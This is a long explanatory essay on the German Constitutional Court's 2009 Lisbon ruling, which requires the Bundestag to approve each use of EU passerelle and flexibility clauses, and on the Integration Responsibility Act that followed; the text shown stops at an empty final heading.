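# Parliamentary integration responsibility: a German check on powers that expand step by step, and whether AI delegation needs one

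## What problem was the German court trying to solve?

Integration responsibility (*Integrationsverantwortung*) is the lasting duty of German state institutions, above all parliament, to keep control over the powers Germany has transferred to the European Union. The duty covers how the Union uses those powers and any later expansion of them. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court set it out on 30 June 2009 in its judgment on the Treaty of Lisbon, an overhaul of the EU's founding treaties. Some clauses in that treaty let governments extend what the Union does, or give up a national veto, without negotiating and ratifying a new treaty. The court held that Germany may agree to use such clauses only after its parliament has expressly approved.

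The Federal Constitutional Court's judgment begins with the *Headnotes to the judgment of the Second Senate of 30 June 2009* (2009) and runs to 421 numbered paragraphs. It refers throughout to two German bodies, the Bundestag and the Bundesrat. The Bundestag is the federal parliament, elected by voters. The Bundesrat represents the governments of Germany's sixteen states, the Länder. It takes part in federal legislation and counts as a second chamber for EU purposes.

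### How the EU gets its powers

The EU rests on treaties between states. Six countries started with coal and steel in 1951 and added the Treaties of Rome in 1957. Between 1986 and 2007, as membership grew to 27, the member governments signed five large amending treaties: the Single European Act, Maastricht, Amsterdam, Nice and Lisbon. Most of them gave the common institutions more to do. Maastricht alone brought in monetary union and new powers over education, culture, health and consumer protection.

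Under the principle of conferral, set out in Article 5 of the European Union's basic treaty, the EU may act only within the competences (legal powers) that the member states have conferred on it. All other competences stay with the states. The EU's institutions therefore cannot take up a new subject merely because they think it useful. They need a treaty article that covers it.

The normal way to add a power to the EU is the ordinary revision procedure in Article 48 of the Treaty on European Union (European Union, 2020). Governments negotiate an amendment at a conference and must all agree on it. It takes effect only when every member state has ratified it under its own constitutional rules. French and Dutch voters rejected the Constitutional Treaty in 2005, and it never came into force. The Lisbon Treaty, which governments signed on 13 December 2007, took over most of its contents. In Germany,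 parliament consents to a treaty and gives it domestic legal effect by passing a statute called the act of approval. The Federal President then signs an instrument of ratification, and Germany deposits it with another government (Italy's, in the case of Lisbon).

Once the Union has a power, another rule sets how many governments must agree before it can use that power. Governments meet in the Council of the European Union, where a minister represents each state. (The European Council is a different body, in which heads of state or government meet.) In a limited number of sensitive areas the Council must act unanimously, so each state has a veto, according to the Council's *Voting system*. The default is qualified majority voting, under which a proposal passes if at least 55% of the states support it, currently 15 of 27, and those states have at least 65% of the EU's population. About 80%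 of EU legislation passes this way, according to the Council's *Qualified majority*, mostly under the ordinary legislative procedure, in which the Council and the European Parliament decide as equals.

For a national parliament, how the EU votes can matter as much as which powers it has. Under unanimity, a German minister can block a proposal, and the Bundestag can hold the government to account for the result. Under qualified majority voting, a law can bind Germany even if the minister votes against it.

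### Three articles of the German constitution

Three provisions of the Basic Law, the German constitution of 1949, govern how far Germany may go along with this.

Article 23 deals with the EU directly. The Bundestag's *Articles 23 and 45* dates it to an amending law of 21 December 1992, the year of the Maastricht Treaty. The article's first paragraph commits Germany to developing a united Europe and lets the federation "transfer sovereign powers by a law with the consent of the Bundesrat", in the Bundestag's translation. Sovereign powers include the power to make rules that bind people in Germany. The government cannot transfer them by signature alone, because the transfer requires a statute. If the transfer changes or supplements the content of the Basic Law, or makes such a change possible, the statute needs two thirds of the members of each chamber, as a constitutional amendment does.

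Article 79(3) prohibits any constitutional amendment, even one with two-thirds support, that affects the principles in Articles 1 and 20, among them human dignity, democracy, the rule of law and the federal order. Lawyers call it the eternity clause. The Federal Constitutional Court describes it as a reaction to historical experience of the "creeping erosion or sudden breakdown" of a free democratic order, so the worry about gradual loss is older than the EU. Article 23 refers back to this clause, and the same principles therefore also limit the powers Germany may transfer to the EU.

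Article 38 gives ordinary citizens a way into court, which neither of the other two articles does by itself. Its text guarantees the right to vote for the Bundestag in free and equal elections. The court reasons that these elections would lose their meaning if the Bundestag no longer had enough to decide. A voter can therefore complain that a treaty takes so much power from the Bundestag that the vote becomes meaningless. In *The Lisbon Case*, a summary of the judgment for the *German Law Journal*, Wohlfahrt likens Article 38 to a hinge because it opens the rest of the constitution to the judges' examination. The court still refused to hear some complaints, such as those about the separation of powers, because the complainants had not tied them closely enough to democracy.

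### The Maastricht judgment of 1993

The court had already used this reading of the right to vote in 1993, when it reviewed the act approving the Maastricht Treaty. The complainants argued that the European institutions had complete control over the treaties, because the Court of Justice, the EU's own court, has the final say at European level on what they mean. Germany was therefore, in their view, surrendering sovereignty itself rather than particular powers. The German judges disagreed, saying that they would check for themselves whether European institutions stayed within the powers they had received and whether the European courts were interpreting the treaties so broadly that they were in effect amending them.

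The ban at the centre of the later dispute comes from the same judgment. The Basic Law forbids giving the EU the competence to decide on its own competences, which German lawyers call *Kompetenz-Kompetenz*. A body with that competence could set the limits of its own powers, so the principle of conferral would no longer restrain it.

The Maastricht Treaty seemed to grant this power in a sentence providing that the Union would give itself the means necessary to attain its objectives. After studying the drafting history at length, the judges concluded that the sentence was a statement of political intent and created no power. They were also reassured that, under Maastricht, governments had to agree unanimously on justice and home affairs, and that their decisions could not become law that applied directly in Germany. The Lisbon Treaty removed that reassurance by bringing the whole field into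 the regular EU system and allowing governments to move from unanimity to majority voting later.

### Clauses that let power grow after ratification

A passerelle clause, or bridging clause, lets governments give up the unanimity rule for a subject and decide by qualified majority instead, without a new treaty. Governments can also use such a clause to bring a subject under the ordinary legislative procedure, which usually ends the veto as well.

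The general passerelle clause, Article 48(7) of the Treaty on European Union, covers most subjects on which the Council still needs unanimity, but not military or defence decisions. The European Council must agree unanimously to switch a subject to majority voting, and the European Parliament must consent. Any national parliament can block the switch by objecting within six months of being notified. Special passerelle clauses cover narrower fields, such as parts of labour law, parts of environmental policy, foreign policy and the EU's multi-year budget plan. Of these, only the family law clause lets national parliaments object.

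For example, suppose a German and a French citizen marry, live in Spain and then divorce. EU rules for such cross-border cases need unanimity in the Council, so Germany can block a rule that conflicts with its own family law. Under the special clause, the Council can decide unanimously to move part of cross-border family law to the ordinary legislative procedure. After that, fifteen governments representing enough of the EU's population can, together with the European Parliament, adopt a rule against Germany's vote. Germany has then lost its veto, even though the EU has gained no new subject to legislate on.

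The flexibility clause, Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union, allows the Union to act where the treaties set an objective but provide no specific power to pursue it. For example, fighting social exclusion is one of the Union's aims. Suppose governments wanted an EU agency to collect data on poverty, and no treaty article provided for one. The Council could create the agency under Article 352 by a unanimous vote, if the Commission (the EU's executive) proposed it and the European Parliament consented.

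In earlier treaties, this clause served the common market. Lisbon extended it, with some safeguards, to nearly everything the treaties cover except foreign and security policy. The Commission must draw national parliaments' attention to each proposal, the Union may not use the clause to harmonise national laws where the treaties rule harmonisation out, and governments cannot use the general passerelle clause to drop the unanimity requirement in Article 352 itself. But no national parliament has to approve a measure before it takes effect.

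So the passerelle clause removes a veto without adding to the list of subjects, while the flexibility clause adds to what the Union does but keeps the veto. Both raise the same difficulty because of when parliament votes. In an ordinary transfer, members of the Bundestag can read what the EU will be able to do, and by which voting rule, before they vote. With these clauses, they approve a mechanism that governments use years later, on a subject and in circumstances that nobody could have put before the members when they voted. EU law does not require the governments to ask parliament again.

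Unanimity is only a partial safeguard, because it requires the consent of the German government but not of the Bundestag. Defenders of the clauses can fairly reply that the government depends on the Bundestag's confidence and will rarely defy it. The people who challenged the Lisbon Treaty in court thought the government's consent was still not an adequate substitute for the Bundestag's.

### The Lisbon case

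Few members of the Bundestag shared their alarm. On 24 April 2008 the chamber passed the act approving the treaty with 515 of 574 votes, and the Bundesrat consented a month later by a two-thirds majority. Parliament also passed two accompanying laws. One amended the Basic Law so that, among other things, the Bundestag could take the EU to the Court of Justice for acting on matters better left to the member states. The other set out how the two chambers would use the rights that the Lisbon Treaty gave to national parliaments, including the right to object to a passerelle decision.

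The challengers came from opposite ends of politics. *The judgment of the Federal Constitutional Court on the Treaty of Lisbon* (2009), a briefing by the Bundestag's research service, lists Peter Gauweiler, a conservative member of the Bundestag; the Left Party's parliamentary group and its members; Klaus Buchner, chairman of the small party ödp; and four other individuals, including Franz Ludwig Graf von Stauffenberg, a former member of the European Parliament. Together they brought four constitutional complaints, which citizens can file when they claim a breach of their own rights. Gauweiler and the Left Party group also brought *Organstreit* proceedings, in which state organs, or parts of them, sue one another over their constitutional rights. The Federal President announced that he would not sign the instrument of ratification until the court had decided.

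As the hearing opened in February 2009, DW's *Treaty Case* (2009) reported an example from Gauweiler's written evidence. A German environment minister wants to ban a type of light bulb but fails to persuade the Bundestag. The minister then takes the same plan to Brussels. If it succeeds there, the ban comes back to Germany as European law, which takes precedence over national statutes. Gauweiler's complaint called this a "circumventing route" around parliament.

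All the constitutional complaints relied on Article 38. The complainants argued that the Bundestag was losing too many of its tasks and that the EU, even with a stronger European Parliament, lacked the democratic legitimacy to take them over. Gauweiler and Buchner went further and claimed that Germany would cease to be a sovereign state, a step that only the German people could take. The Left Party's members feared that an EU committed to open markets was pushing aside national social policy, and cited two judgments of December 2007 in which the Court of Justice had restricted the right to strike. Their parliamentary group added that Lisbon would weaken the Bundestag's say over sending German troops abroad.

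Most of this failed. On 30 June 2009 the court upheld the act of approval and the constitutional amendment, but not all of the accompanying statute on parliament's rights. It found that under Lisbon the EU remained an association of sovereign states, the Bundestag still had enough matters of substance to decide, and German troops would still need the Bundestag's consent before going abroad. According to the Federal Constitutional Court's press release of the same day, *Act Approving the Treaty of Lisbon compatible with the Basic Law* (2009), the statute infringed Article 38 in conjunction with Article 23 because it gave the Bundestag and the Bundesrat too little part in European lawmaking and treaty change. In particular, a right to object could not replace a requirement for approval.

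The judges barred Germany from depositing its instrument of ratification until a corrected statute was in force. All eight agreed on the outcome, and seven agreed on the reasoning. Gauweiler had mostly lost his case, and the judges ordered the state to pay half of his legal costs on his constitutional complaint.

The fault therefore lay in German law. The treaty's clauses stayed as written, but the rules on how Germany's government could agree to their use had to change. That remedy presupposes that the Bundestag's vote of April 2008, despite its large majority, could not settle everything the treaty might later make possible. Parliament could hardly have known which vetoes governments would want to give up ten years later, or what they would try to do under an article that names aims but no powers. Yet requiring a full new treaty for every such step would make the clauses pointless. The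 court's problem was how a parliament's one-time consent could cover a power that keeps growing.

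## Why did the court hold that one act of consent is not enough?

The court's reasoning begins with how institutions behave once they have power, and ends with a rule about when a parliament has really agreed to something. The steps stretch over some eighty paragraphs of the Bundesverfassungsgericht's *Judgment of 30 June 2009* (2009), to give the Federal Constitutional Court its German name. In logical order they are:

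1. Institutions that receive powers tend to develop on their own, and a state that joins them must accept some of this (paragraph 237).
2. An institution that can develop its powers dynamically is on a path towards setting its own limits (paragraph 238).
3. The constitution therefore forbids blanket authorisations. If a treaty clause comes close to being one but still allows a safe reading, Germany may accept it only with safeguards in its own law (paragraph 239).
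4. Parliament can consent in advance to a later treaty change only if it can foresee, when it ratifies, how much influence Germany will lose (paragraph 318).

If parliament cannot foresee the loss, its vote on the treaty does not cover the later step. Parliament has to vote again when governments want to take that step.

Much of this was settled German law by 2009. The court had held in 1981, and again in the Maastricht judgment, that the treaties must lay down a clear and predictable integration programme, meaning the set of powers and purposes that parliament accepts in the act of approval. The remedy was new, and Grimm (2009) explains in *Defending Sovereign Statehood against Transforming the European Union into a State* that the judges had upheld the treaty, so they could deal with its dangers only inside Germany. Where EU institutions may change the treaties without national ratification,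 German law has to make up for the missing ratification.

### How much drift must a state accept?

In paragraph 237 the judges conceded that an act of approval can only outline a programme, and that politics within it will develop in ways nobody fixed beforehand. They also expressly accepted two generous ways of reading treaties. Under the doctrine of implied powers, an institution also has the unstated powers it needs to use its stated ones. Under the rule of *effet utile*, judges prefer the reading that gives a clause practical effect. If the EU may manage fish stocks, for instance, it can presumably keep a register of fishing boats even though no article mentions one.

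A constitutional problem arises when powers grow beyond what such readings could produce. Paragraph 242 describes two cases, one in which the content of a power becomes clear only once the EU has used it, and one in which EU institutions can change the decision-making procedure themselves. Paragraph 243 requires a statute for any change in the wording of the treaties.

Halberstam and Möllers, law professors then at Michigan and Göttingen, think this line is unworkable. In *The German Constitutional Court says "Ja zu Deutschland!"*, they point out that the court spoke of "modification" of treaty law, which is looser than formal amendment. Any substantial reinterpretation of a treaty modifies it in this sense, and not all reinterpretations can require fresh ratification. Earlier treaties had also let the Council change the number of European Commissioners, or of Advocates General at the Court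 of Justice, by unanimous vote, and the German judges did not object. Halberstam and Möllers think the loose term lets the court decide which changes matter.

It is reasonable to treat an extra Advocate General as housekeeping, because the change removes no German veto and gives the EU nothing new to regulate. But this reasoning justifies the outcome better than it justifies paragraph 243, which covers any change in wording. It also doesn't address expansive interpretation, which the judges named as a danger in paragraph 238. A reinterpretation leaves the wording unchanged, so parliament has nothing to vote on.

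The court's claim about a path towards institutions setting their own limits is a prediction, and paragraph 238 gives no example of an institution that has reached that point. The prediction fits the passerelle clauses badly, because a switch to majority voting gives the EU no new subjects to act on, and the clauses have no further use once every eligible subject has switched. The judges themselves found in paragraph 322 that nothing in the Lisbon Treaty gives the EU the competence to decide on its own competences. The prediction is far more convincing for the flexibility clause, which lets the EU act in pursuit of the treaties' broad aims.

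### The flexibility clause as a blank cheque

Halberstam and Möllers, both critics of the judgment, call the court's objection to the clause perhaps its most plausible one, because the clause's near-universal scope leaves the EU's competences open-ended, but they criticize the remedy. The court required a statute for each use of the clause (paragraphs 328 and 417), even for common-market uses, which it had accepted in 1993 without any special national procedure.

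Other critics deny that the clause had grown. Its predecessor, Article 308 of the old treaty, allowed action "in the course of the operation of the common market", and the court treated the loss of those words as a major extension. Niedobitek, in *The Lisbon Case of 30 June 2009*, replies that scholars had long agreed that the phrase had not prevented any action and only meant that the institutions should give the common market priority. He considers the Lisbon version narrower because it confines action to policies that the treaties define and requires the European Parliament's consent, where before the Parliament only gave an opinion. Kämmerer (2012), in *Integrationsverantwortung*, argues more mildly that the new clause is not noticeably broader than the old one, and that nobody had thought national parliaments needed to be involved when the old one was used.

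The court's defenders can argue that this evidence supports the court. If a phrase in the treaty limited nothing in practice, then practice had gone beyond the text that parliaments approved, which is the kind of drift the court described. But that doesn't explain why the same court tolerated the practice in 1993. Its judges knew about it, since they described the old clause as allowing EU law to develop without formal treaty change.

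The burden of the court's remedy is clearest in minor cases. Kottmann and Wohlfahrt (2009), in *Der gespaltene Wächter* ("The Divided Gatekeeper"), list measures of a kind that would now need a formal German statute, including a programme to encourage active European citizenship and an amendment to the rules for opening the European Communities' historical archives. They argue that requiring a statute regardless of a measure's importance is disproportionate. They also fault the judges for passing over an established counter-argument that using the clause transfers no new power and only carries out one that parliament transferred long ago.

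The complaint about proportion can be partly answered, because somebody has to decide which measures are minor. If the government decides, parliament loses the control the court wanted it to have. If parliament exempts a whole class in advance, it is again approving measures it has not seen. But the court accepted a simpler parliamentary vote for some narrow passerelle clauses, and it never explained why a simpler vote could not also cover the archives. The worry about an open-ended clause is sound, but it does not justify requiring a statute every time the clause is used.

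### What could parliament foresee?

For the passerelle clauses, the court's argument depends on how far their effects can be foreseen. The judges weakened that argument before making it by admitting, in paragraph 317, that the overall loss of German influence is "at least generally ascertainable". Majority voting and the ordinary legislative procedure are the EU's normal methods, and anyone can look up how they work. Halberstam and Möllers likewise argue that the clauses tighten integration, but that the scope of the tightening is "perfectly defined".

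The court also requires parliament to judge whether the EU's democratic legitimation is still sufficient for Germany to accept being outvoted (paragraphs 317 and 319). Suppose governments propose majority voting on taxation twenty years after ratification. Members who approved the treaty in 2008 knew what a qualified majority was, but they couldn't know how much power the EU would hold by then, or how well European elections and public debate would let an outvoted population make itself heard.

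Halberstam and Möllers' second argument is harder to answer. The member states could have put all these subjects under majority voting in the Lisbon Treaty itself. If parliament may approve that, Halberstam and Möllers say, the court gave no reason why parliament may not approve the smaller step of letting governments do so later, one subject at a time.

But the inference from greater to lesser depends on the same body holding both powers. Had the treaty abolished the veto on taxation outright, the Bundestag would have considered that specific change and decided on it. A passerelle clause moves the decision to governments. The Bundestag can bring down a chancellor afterwards, but it cannot restore a lost veto alone, because that would need another treaty change agreed by every state.

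This defence depends on who gives up the veto and has little to do with foresight, and the judgment supports this. Some special passerelle clauses cover matters so specific that the court did not require a statute for them, but under paragraph 320 the government still may not give up the veto without a parliamentary vote. So the loss of the veto makes a vote necessary, and foreseeability affects how formal that vote must be. Paragraph 318, which requires foreseeability "including in the individual case", gives the test more weight than the rest of the judgment does.

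### Three safeguards the court rejected

The court required German lawmakers to vote on each particular passerelle decision. The Lisbon Treaty already required unanimity for these decisions and, under two of the clauses, gave national parliaments a right to object, but the court did not accept these safeguards as a substitute for that vote. Nor did it accept a general consent given by German lawmakers in advance.

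Unanimity among governments gives the German government a veto, but the court did not rely on that veto because the governments' representatives "may not always sufficiently realise" how much veto power they are giving up for future cases (paragraph 318). A government that gives up its veto to win a deal this year also gives it up for every later proposal in the field, including ones that a different government would strongly oppose.

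Niedobitek reads the passage as plain mistrust of the federal government. As a claim that parliament knows better, the passage is weak, because ministers have civil servants who follow Council votes full-time, and a backbencher is unlikely to understand the value of a veto better than they do. Kiiver (2009), in *German Participation in EU Decision-Making after the Lisbon Case*, gives a better reason for requiring parliament's approval. He does not expect approval votes to restrain the government, since a stable majority in the Bundestag will rarely defeat its own government. But the votes do create a debate in which the opposition can speak and the government has to explain its choice. He thought the Left Party would make use of it.

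Halberstam and Möllers object that parliament will gain no real influence over negotiations between governments and will be blamed for results that the government has shaped. The court would have accepted at least the point about blame, but the judges saw that exposure as a benefit. In paragraph 236 they tied democratic legitimation to decisions for which citizens can hold parliament accountable, and in paragraph 413 they wrote that the two chambers take on political responsibility towards citizens when they consent. The judgment does not discuss whether exposing members to blame is worth much when they have little influence over the deal.

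Halberstam and Möllers also say that the constitution already contained the right tool. Article 23(3) lets the Bundestag state a position before the government takes part in EU lawmaking. Parliament can use this to commit the government but doesn't have to, which suits a system where the majority and the cabinet usually want the same thing. In their view, the court bypassed this specific rule by relying on the general one in Article 23(1). The judges may have found the specific rule too weak. According to the Bundestag's own account of the procedure, the government must base its negotiations on the Bundestag's opinion but may depart from it for compelling reasons of foreign or integration policy, so the cabinet makes the final decision. Their objection depends on whether dropping a veto counts as EU lawmaking or as a change to the treaty. The court treated it as a treaty change, and the purpose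 of the special clauses, which is to alter a procedure that the treaty lays down, supports that.

In paragraphs 319 and 414, the court holds that a parliament's power to block a switch within six months is not equivalent to ratification. A parliament can say no under either rule, but if the Bundestag does nothing because it is busy, divided or unaware, the change goes through unless its approval is required.

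Kottmann and Wohlfahrt find the ruling contradictory. Article 48 gives national legislatures a larger role in weightier changes. Ordinary revision requires ratification, simplified revision requires approval under national rules, and the passerelle allows only an objection. They argue that if the court found the right to object inadequate, it should have held the treaty incompatible with the constitution. They suspect that the judges had serious doubts about the treaty but did not want to halt integration. Schönberger (2009) was blunter, writing that judges who meant what they said should never have approved the treaty. Niedobitek adds an argument from EU law. Because the treaty itself specifies what national parliaments may do, he does not think a state can treat that role as a minimum and add to it.

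Kiiver answers both objections. Under EU law, a minister may commit a member state in the Council, and a protocol to the treaties lets each state decide how its parliament controls that minister. The right to object operates at European level, where any one national parliament can block a decision for all member states. The German approval rule is domestic and governs only when the German government may agree, so the two are compatible. This also removes most of the contradiction, because paragraph 239 allows a borderline clause if domestic law supplies the missing safeguard. Kiiver's answer does not resolve the complaint that Germany has removed gradations the governments created deliberately.

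The court said that parliament must be given a deadline, but that its silence must not count as approval (paragraph 320). Parliament also may not consent "in the abstract" to decisions that nobody has drafted yet (paragraph 413). The Bundestag therefore has to wait for the actual proposal and cannot pass a standing law that lets the government agree to any future switch in environmental policy.

Kottmann and Wohlfahrt, though critical of much else, give the clearest account of why this follows from the idea of responsibility. People are responsible for the consequences of decisions they make freely and consciously. A member of parliament who let a deadline pass may have favoured the change, opposed it without finding a majority, or never heard of it, and voters cannot tell which. A recorded vote removes that uncertainty. Similarly, members who consent in the abstract can later say they never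 had this particular case in mind.

The court did not apply the principle evenly. In criminal law and social security, the treaty lets a government use an "emergency brake" to suspend a proposal and refer it to the European Council. The judges held that the German representative may use the brake only on parliament's instruction. Halberstam and Möllers point out that if parliament is deadlocked or fails to act, the government cannot use the brake and the more integrated procedure goes ahead. Under the passerelle clauses, by contrast, parliament's silence blocks integration. The court's reasoning about conscious decisions does not explain this difference, and Halberstam and Möllers assume that the judges created it by accident.

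### What "permanent" means

In paragraph 245, the court gives German constitutional organs a "permanent responsibility" for integration. This responsibility covers the transfer of powers and the design of European decision-making, and its purpose is to keep the political systems of Germany and the EU democratic. The court adds in paragraph 413 that parliament's responsibility continues after it approves a treaty and extends to how the treaty is carried out.

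Parliament's responsibility is permanent, but it becomes a duty to vote only when governments propose one of the steps the court listed. Most EU laws need no German approval because they rest on powers that parliament has already transferred in a foreseeable way. Kottmann and Wohlfahrt examined every passage in which the term *Integrationsverantwortung* appears and found that the responsibility binds the government and both chambers, and that it can require them to act or to refrain from acting. They also noted that the term could as easily mean a responsibility to make integration succeed, but the court used it almost entirely for guarding limits and chose the weaker term "openness" for promoting integration.

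A permanent duty also limits what parliament may do with its own rights, and Niedobitek's main complaint is about this limit. If the accompanying statute gave parliament too few rights, the court could have struck it down, explained the constitutional requirements, and left the Bundestag, the Bundesrat and the government to settle their relations themselves. Instead, the court prescribed what the new statute must contain and made ratification conditional on it. Niedobitek finds it strange that the validity of an act approving a treaty should depend on the wording of an ordinary law.

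The successful complaints came from voters relying on Article 38, and the Bundestag cannot waive a right that belongs to them. If a comfortable majority could hand parliament's say to the government, as more or less happened in April 2008, the voters' right would protect nothing. This justifies requiring a vote, but it is less clear that it justifies the court's settling in detail which clause needs a statute. Some critics thought the court was patronising parliament.

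Halberstam and Möllers point out another inconsistency. In disputes over the development of NATO, the court had limited parliamentary participation rather than creating duties of it. The judges cite one of these NATO decisions in paragraph 413 to support parliament's responsibility. The best explanation is that NATO's decisions bind states, while EU law applies directly to people and companies in Germany and takes precedence over national statutes. In paragraph 236, the court names direct effect within the domestic legal order as a special reason to forbid blanket authorisations. The German parliament can still legislate against a NATO strategy if it has not already done so, but it cannot override an EU regulation by passing a statute.

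Not all early commentators were hostile. Schorkopf (2009) judged the decision more farsighted in its reasoning than the Maastricht judgment on which it built.

### If every state required a statute

Kiiver calls it "absolutely legitimate" to hold that the original ratification already covers later uses of these clauses, and says this is their whole point. Full ratification in a growing number of states had proved slow and prone to crisis, especially in states that held referendums. Governments wanted to keep it for major overhauls and use a simpler procedure for routine changes.

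Other countries' institutions mostly took that view. The Czech Constitutional Court considered the transfer of powers specific enough and in any case open to its own review. The Dutch Council of State, which advises on legislation, raised no fundamental objection. France's Constitutional Council required a constitutional amendment once, before ratification, but not before each later use. The German judges had one similar precedent, a British act of 2008 that gave parliament binding control over such decisions. Kiiver found no other state that required formal ratification by both chambers.

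If every member state required a statute, the general passerelle clause would lose much of its purpose. The simplified revision procedure in Article 48(6) already provides for a European Council decision that takes effect once every state has approved it. A passerelle decision that needed 27 statutes would be nearly the same. It would still spare governments a convention, an intergovernmental conference and the drafting of new text, but that is a modest gain.

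Delay would be the main drawback. If each of 27 parliaments independently had a 95% chance (an invented figure) of passing its statute within six months, the chance that all of them would finish in time would be 0.95^27, or about 25%. Under a right to object, the same delays would not hold up the decision, because silence would count as consent. Parliament could already block a decision under the general clause, so the only change the German rule makes there is that inaction now blocks the decision. The rule changes more under the flexibility clause and most of the special passerelle clauses, because the treaty gave national parliaments no power to block decisions under them.

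The German court was interpreting the Basic Law and never claimed that its rule should hold for every member state. The clauses are easier to use if one member has this requirement than if all 27 do. The rule still affects Germany's partners, because under unanimity a decision fails for all of them if Germany has not passed the required statute. Kämmerer sees some benefit for them, because once the Bundestag has expressly agreed to a measure whose legal basis is in dispute, the German court is unlikely to declare later that the EU had no power to adopt it.

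## What must parliament approve, and in what form?

Parliament took twelve weeks to replace the accompanying statute that had failed in court. The new Responsibility for Integration Act (*Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz*, or IntVG) dates from 22 September 2009 and took effect on 25 September, the day Germany deposited its instrument of ratification in Rome.

The 2008 statute gave the two chambers no separate vote on clauses that let EU powers grow. Parliament had only asked the government to report on upcoming decisions and to seek agreement with the Bundestag before voting, according to Gröning-von Thüna in *Die neuen Begleitgesetze zum Vertrag von Lissabon aus Sicht des Deutschen Bundestages*. The new Act made parliament's approval a legal requirement. Its drafters had little left to decide about the form of approval, because the judgment had already specified it for each clause.

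### Which clauses need a statute

Sections 2 to 8 of the Act cover the treaty clauses in the table below. TEU stands for the Treaty on European Union and TFEU for the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. "Resolution" means a simple resolution of the Bundestag. The Bundesrat must pass one too if the matter affects certain interests of the Länder.

| Treaty clause (section of the Act) | What it allows | Form of approval | Without approval |
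|---|---|---|---|
| Art. 48(6) TEU (s. 2) | Simplified change to the treaty rules on internal policies, without new EU powers | Statute | The change cannot enter into force |
| Art. 218(8) and 311(3) TFEU (s. 3(1)) | EU accession to the European Convention on Human Rights; new rules on the EU's revenue | Statute | The decision cannot enter into force |
| Art. 25(2), 223(1) and 262 TFEU (s. 3(2)) | More rights for EU citizens; common rules for European elections; EU court jurisdiction over intellectual property | Statute | The provisions cannot enter into force |
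| Art. 42(2) TEU (s. 3(3)) | A common EU defence | Resolution before the European vote, then a statute | Germany must vote no; after a yes vote, the decision still needs the statute |
| Art. 48(7) TEU (s. 4(1)) | General passerelle clause | Statute | Germany must vote no |
| Art. 81(3) TFEU (s. 4(2)) | Passerelle clause for cross-border family law | Statute | Germany must vote no |
| Art. 31(3) TEU and 312(2) TFEU (s. 5) | Passerelle clauses for foreign policy and the multi-year budget plan | Resolution | Germany must vote no |
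| Art. 153(2), 192(2) and 333 TFEU (s. 6) | Passerelle clauses for parts of labour law, parts of environmental policy, and enhanced cooperation | Resolution | Germany must vote no |
| Art. 83(1) and 86(4) TFEU (s. 7(1)) | New fields of crime for EU criminal law; wider powers for the European Public Prosecutor | Statute | Germany must vote no |
| Art. 308(3) TFEU (s. 7(2)) | Changes to the statute of the European Investment Bank | Statute | Germany must vote no |
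| Art. 352 TFEU (s. 8) | Flexibility clause | Statute | Germany must vote no |

Enhanced cooperation, in the row for section 6, lets a group of states adopt a common law while the others stay out. Article 333 allows that group to drop the unanimity requirement among its members. The Bundestag's English translation, *Responsibility for Integration Act*, mistakenly cites Article 331 here, which concerns states that join such a group later. The German text in the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Integrationsverantwortungsgesetz* (2009) correctly cites Article 333.

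A statute takes longer than a resolution and involves more people. The Bundestag passes the bill, the Bundesrat must consent, the Federal President signs it, and it must appear in the official gazette before it takes effect. A resolution needs only one vote in the Bundestag, by a majority of those voting, unless Länder interests bring in the Bundesrat. These interests include subjects on which the federation cannot legislate and subjects on which a federal law would need the Bundesrat's consent.

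Section 7 covers clauses that add to the EU's powers. Article 83(1) lets the EU set minimum rules on crimes and penalties in fields that the treaty lists. The Council can unanimously extend that list as crime develops, if the European Parliament consents. The court had treated such an extension as equivalent to a treaty amendment. In *Systematischer Kommentar zu den Lissabon-Begleitgesetzen*, a commentary on the Act and its companion laws, von Arnauld and Hufeld (2018) call the approval that Germany now requires a *Mandatsgesetz*, a statute that gives the minister a mandate to vote yes. They think parliament has good reason to keep this control, since a longer list leaves Germany less freedom to decide what is a crime.

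Whether a step needs a statute or a resolution depends on the court's test of foreseeability, not on the step's political weight. Giving up the German veto over sanctions against a foreign government requires only a Bundestag resolution, because foreign policy has its own passerelle clause. But an EU regulation on opening historical archives requires a statute if it rests on the flexibility clause.

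Some clauses in the treaties also overlap, so governments can sometimes choose which one to use. Böttner (2020), in *The Commission's initiative on the passerelle clauses*, points out that both the general clause and a special one cover foreign policy, but the special one does not require the European Parliament's consent or allow national parliaments to object. In Germany, choosing the special clause also means that parliament approves by resolution instead of by statute.

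Environmental taxes show the same problem. The special clause for environmental policy covers measures that are mainly fiscal, so governments could use it to move a pollution tax to majority voting, and Germany would need only a Bundestag resolution. But if the tax's main purpose falls under energy policy, governments would have to use the general clause instead, and Germany would need a statute. The required form can therefore depend on how EU lawyers classify a fuel tax, even though Germany loses its veto either way.

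This is a limited weakness in the Act, because under either route the Bundestag must vote before Germany agrees. The choice of route matters most for the Bundesrat, which always takes part in passing a statute but only sometimes in passing a resolution.

### Why Germany may not abstain

When parliament must approve depends on the clause. For most decisions under sections 2 and 3, the treaties require every member state to approve the decision under its own constitutional rules. The German government can therefore vote yes in Brussels and bring the bill to parliament afterwards. If the bill fails, the decision does not take effect anywhere in the EU.

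Under sections 4 to 8, the European vote is final, with no later ratification. The Act therefore allows the German representative to approve a proposal only after the approving statute is in force or the resolution has passed. Otherwise, the representative must reject it. A common defence requires both a Bundestag resolution before the European Council votes and a statute afterwards.

The ban on abstention closes a loophole in European voting rules, which allow a unanimous decision even if some states don't vote for it. Under Article 238(4), in EUR-Lex's *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2016), abstentions "shall not prevent the adoption by the Council of acts which require unanimity". Members of the European Council can also abstain without blocking a decision, according to EU Monitor's *European Council decides by unanimity*. If 26 states voted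 yes and Germany abstained, the proposal would pass. Without the ban, a government that lacked parliament's approval could have given up the veto by abstaining.

The rule has some effect even without a formal vote. The European Council has always tried to get every member's agreement, so a chancellor who stayed silent in such a discussion would be letting the decision through, and the Act requires the chancellor to object.

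The duty binds the German government only under German law. If a chancellor voted yes without a statute, the Bundestag could sue in the Federal Constitutional Court, but the European decision would probably stand, because the treaty does not make a member's vote depend on national authorisation. That is one reason the Act also regulates the right of rejection in section 10, which takes effect at European level.

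National parliaments have a right to object to a passerelle decision, and section 10 sets out who may use it in Germany. If the initiative mainly concerns a subject on which only the federation may legislate, the Bundestag decides whether to reject it. In all other cases, either the Bundestag or the Bundesrat can reject it. The president of the rejecting chamber notifies the EU institutions directly and only informs the government.

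### A tax proposal from start to finish

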